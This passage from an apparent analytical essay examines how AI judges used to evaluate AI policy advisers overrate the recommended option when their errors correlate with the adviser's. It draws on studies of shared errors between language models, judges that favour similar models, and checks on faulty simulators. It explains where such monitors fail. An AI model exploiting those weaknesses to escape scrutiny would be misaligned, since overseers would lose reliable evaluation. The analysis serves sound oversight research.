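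### How much the judge overrates the recommended option

Suppose each of the ten schemes would have found work for exactly 60,000 people, so no recommendation is better than any other. The adviser's estimate for each scheme is 60,000 plus an error, and so is the judge's. The errors follow a bell curve around zero and are unrelated from one scheme to the next. The judge's errors have a standard deviation of s, and their correlation with the adviser's errors is r. The bias follows in three steps:

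1. The adviser recommends the scheme on which its own error is highest. With k schemes, this error is on average m standard deviations above zero, where m is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard bell curve. The value of m is about 1.54 for 10 options and 2.51 for 100.
2. For each standard deviation by which the adviser's error exceeds zero, the judge's error is on average r of its own standard deviations above zero.
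3. On the recommended scheme, the judge's average error is therefore:

overrating = r × s × m

If the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 2,000 jobs, the adviser receives this much undeserved credit on average:

| Correlation between errors | 10 options | 100 options |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 1,850 jobs | 3,010 jobs |
| 1 | 3,080 jobs | 5,020 jobs |

If the judge's errors have a correlation of 0 with the adviser's, the judge underrates the recommendation as often as it overrates it, and its errors cancel over many decisions. A correlation of 1 is like letting the adviser grade itself, as the Congressional Budget Office did with its stimulus forecast. The size of the adviser's errors doesn't matter, because it changes neither which of them is highest nor how they correlate with the judge's errors.

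A judge's independence from the adviser can therefore matter more than its accuracy. If a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1,000 jobs and a correlation of 0.9 with the adviser's errors, it overrates the adviser's pick from ten options by about 1,390 jobs. A judge with twice the standard deviation but a correlation of 0.2 overrates the pick by about 620. The more accurate judge is typically closer to the truth on a single decision, but over a hundred decisions the random errors mostly average out and the more independent judge gives the fairer score.

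Ordinary accuracy tests would miss this bias. Across all ten schemes the judge's errors average zero, and the overrating appears only on the scheme the adviser picked. Having the judge estimate the adopted scheme as well doesn't help, because the judge doesn't overrate both schemes equally. The same approach did help when a robot simulator underestimated every controller.

The overrating is largest when the schemes are about equally good. If they differ in quality, the adviser's choice depends partly on those differences, and the overrating shrinks. It falls by about 29 per cent when quality varies as much as the adviser's errors.

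### How far language models share errors

The formula needs a value for r. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On another set, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so part of the excess may reflect the questions rather than the models.

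The same study includes a test that is closer to grading policies. Twenty models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the matches by hand. The difference between a model's rating and the human one is a numerical error, like the judge's error in the formula. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors correlated at about 0.65. Mistakes by the human raters would raise this figure, because each mistake affects both models' errors. If 0.65 applied to the training schemes, a judge would overrate the pick from ten by about one standard deviation of its own error.

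More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that allows for the fact that accurate models agree whenever both are right:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of questions correctly, and each question has three wrong answers. If their mistakes were independent and spread evenly across the wrong answers, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3 = 65 per cent of questions. If they actually agree on 83 per cent, about halfway between 65 and 100, their similarity is about 0.5. Across 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with accuracy.

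Those models are old, but newer ones also share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had language models choose the better of two answers on 400 pairs where the right choice was known. The last column of the table converts each group into an equivalent number of independent judges, using n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × average correlation].

| Judges | Average accuracy | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
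|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The three models in the last row come from three companies. They make few mistakes, so the estimate of 0.56 is uncertain, with an interval from 0.42 to 0.68. Adjusting for each question's difficulty for the small models barely changed the correlation among the strong models. On a second dataset, the three models in the last row again had the most similar errors, at 0.60, but the Gemini models' errors were hardly more similar than the small models' errors.

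These correlations are based on verdicts scored only as right or wrong, so they are a rough guide to r, which also depends on the size of the errors. Forecasting is closer to an evaluator's task, and Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) found in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* that many leading models make highly correlated predictions about future events. But accurate forecasters should agree to some extent, so similar predictions don't prove similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) points out that research on AI forecasting has concentrated on accuracy and neglected the correlation of errors between models.

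Using a panel of judges doesn't solve the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, and the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member. In the formula, if several judges each have a correlation of 0.6 with the adviser and equally large errors, averaging them reduces the random error but leaves the overrating at 1,850 jobs.

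### Judges that favour similar models

Shared errors also affect comparisons between advisers. Kim and colleagues tested this by making one model the judge and using its answers as the answer key for the others. The judge then marks a wrong answer as correct if it matches the judge's own, and marks a right answer as wrong on any question the judge gets wrong.

Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A weaker adviser gets 60 of those 80 right and none of the other 20. A stronger one gets all 80 right and 10 of the other 20. When the judge and either adviser are both wrong, they give the same answer 60 per cent of the time.

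| | Weaker adviser | Stronger adviser |
|---|---|---|
| True score | 60 | 90 |
| Right answers that the judge accepts | 60 | 80 |
| Wrong answers that the judge shares | 12 | 6 |
| Judged score | 72 | 86 |

The gap shrinks from 30 points to 14. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in their data, with judges overrating models less accurate than themselves and underrating more accurate ones. They also found cases in which a judge greatly overrated models from its own company. An adviser that is right where its judge is wrong is therefore likely to lose marks for it.

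Goel and colleagues tested whether AI judges in general favour models similar to themselves. Nine judges marked written answers to exam questions without an answer key. The researchers measured each model's similarity to the judge separately, using multiple-choice versions of the questions. Judges gave higher scores to more similar models, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this correlation, because models similar to an accurate judge tend to be accurate too. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65.

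In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent on the multiple-choice questions and the Llama model 51. The study doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher marks, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its abilities.

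### Whether models can tell when a simulator is wrong

A judge could avoid some shared errors by recognising when the adviser's evidence is unreliable. Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SIRIS* with simulators that predict how fast a computer system will answer requests to a language model. They altered one calculation in an accurate simulator. One altered version gave each pair of chips its own network link, although the real chips had to share links.

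An error like this matters only for some workloads. The researchers therefore built 29 pairs of problems. Within each pair, the simulator had the same fault and recommended the same design out of four, but the recommendation was right despite the fault in one problem and wrong in the other. A model that always followed the simulator would score 50 per cent, and so would one that always detected the fault but could not determine whether it made the recommendation wrong.

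Thirteen models could read the simulator's code, its results and a description of the real system. Each made a choice and then reviewed it. The table gives the final accuracy of six of the models.

| Model | Recommendation right (%) | Recommendation wrong (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92 | 99 | 95 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79 | 93 | 86 |
| Grok 4.7 | 77 | 56 | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87 | 39 | 63 |
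| Grok 4.5 | 100 | 2 | 51 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 99 | 0 | 49 |

Only the first two did well on both kinds of problem, and the other eleven averaged between 49 and 67 per cent. About a quarter of the responses that identified the fault still chose the wrong design. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol to check the code against the description, it identified the fault in 166 of 174 responses, up from 112 without that instruction. It chose the right design over a bad recommendation 25 more times, but made 16 more mistakes when the recommendation was good. The instruction may have hinted that something was wrong.

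The two best results are impressive, but the task was easier than judging a policy model because the AI models could read the faulty code and compare it with an accurate description of the system. An epidemic model may omit something that nobody has written down. Hwang and colleagues also tested only one kind of computer system, and took the right answers from the unaltered simulator rather than real hardware.

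*Simulate, Reason, Decide* (Yang, Li and Rodríguez, 2026) tested language models on choosing between simulators of Covid-19, measles and supply chains. Its method, MechSim, gives the language model a map of each simulator's assumptions and reruns the simulator with some of them changed. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, MechSim chose Covid simulators whose forecast errors were on average 2.04 higher than those of the best available simulator, compared with 2.59 to 3.91 for three other language-model methods.

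MechSim also ranked policies better than the alternatives in most tests. For Covid, 82 per cent of its top three policies were among those that a more detailed simulator ranked highest, compared with 63 to 71 per cent for the other methods. For measles, MechSim scored 61 per cent, while one of the other methods scored 72. These scores are only as reliable as the detailed simulator used as the benchmark. Yang and colleagues also used several language models to score MechSim's explanations, so that part of the evaluation could suffer from shared errors.

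### The case for learned judges

Learned judges are fast and inexpensive, which could justify accepting some bias. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had several models make about 5,000 judgements on essays, chatbot replies and other texts. Jev, a model that chooses between permitted answers without writing text, cost about six cents and took 29 seconds. The most expensive of the main language-model judges cost about $20. At these prices, an evaluator can score every option the adviser considered under many different assumptions, while a panel of economists might have time for only two or three options.

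Evaluators can also test an AI judge on thousands of cases, and rerun it after changing one detail of the question. The studies above could measure shared errors only because the models answered so many questions. It would be much harder to find out how far a minister's advisers share assumptions with the auditors who later assess them.

Human judges aren't fully independent either. Kohli applied the same calculation to human annotators and found the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. But bulk tests need cases with known answers, so they can't include the untaken options that the judge is supposed to assess.

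### Separate data and judges of different kinds

Training the judge on different data from the adviser might lower r. None of these studies tests that directly, but the company that built a model is a rough proxy for its training data, since companies choose their own. Using a judge from another company seems to help little. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Gemini models. Companies may still train on much of the same public text, including the commentary that causes hindsight contamination.

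Even separate datasets can contain the same bias. A sepsis adviser and its judge could learn from different hospitals' records, but if doctors at both hospitals treat sicker patients more aggressively and the records don't fully capture how sick patients were, both systems would underestimate the benefit of drugs.

Pairing strong models with weak ones looks more promising. The average error correlation between leading models and small open-weight ones was only 0.07. This is partly because their error rates differ. A model that is wrong 11 per cent of the time and one that is wrong 34 per cent of the time can't have a correlation above about 0.49, even if the weaker one repeats every mistake of the stronger. Averaging two equally accurate judges, one with a correlation of 0.6 and the other with a correlation of 0, would halve the overrating. In practice the weaker judge also adds random error.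 In Hossain and colleagues' test, a majority vote of six leading and five small models was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

Judges that work differently don't necessarily make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch compared ordinary language models with two models that return probabilities instead of text, Jev and Perplexity's Decider. The language models repeated 96 per cent of Jev's most confident errors, compared with about 50 per cent expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5 and 48 per cent. Passing uncertain cases from Jev or the Decider to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge.

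The Decider is an adapted language model, so this test did not compare very different methods. A synthetic control would give a more distinct second opinion on a policy, because its usual errors have little to do with a language model's training data. Evaluators could run placebo tests on both methods and measure how much their errors overlap.

### Human checks and estimates fixed in advance

Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of model and judge against known answers. For an adviser, the check has to use the options it recommended, because a random sample of options would show no bias. In the example with ten schemes and a correlation of 0.6, an evaluator who learned the true results of 25 recommendations from separate decisions could estimate the overrating of 1,850 jobs with a standard error of about 350.

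Such checks can't be very sparse. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and co-authors that a judge no more capable than the model it evaluates can at most halve the number of known answers required. An evaluator who would need 1,000 known answers without a judge still needs at least 500 with one.

No one knows what would have happened had a decision like Brexit gone the other way, so a human expert could only add another estimate. The expert's errors may also correlate with the adviser's, because language models learn from what experts write.

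Evaluators can also require the judge to record its final estimates before it sees the advice. This prevents a persuasive argument from influencing the judge, but it doesn't remove errors that the two already share. Suppose reading the adviser's reasons would raise the correlation between their errors from 0.4 to 0.7. With ten options, recording the estimates first would reduce the overrating from about 2,160 jobs to 1,230.

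*SIRIS* offers only indirect evidence on this remedy, because it gave models simulation results rather than an adviser's arguments. When GPT-5.6 Sol saw the faulty simulator's code but not its results, it chose the simulator's wrong design in 31 of 87 attempts. Adding the predicted results raised this to 59, and adding detailed simulation records instead raised it to 69. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the corresponding figures were 3, 3 and 10. The results misled GPT-5.6 Sol, the weaker model, much more easily, even though it could have used the code to question them.
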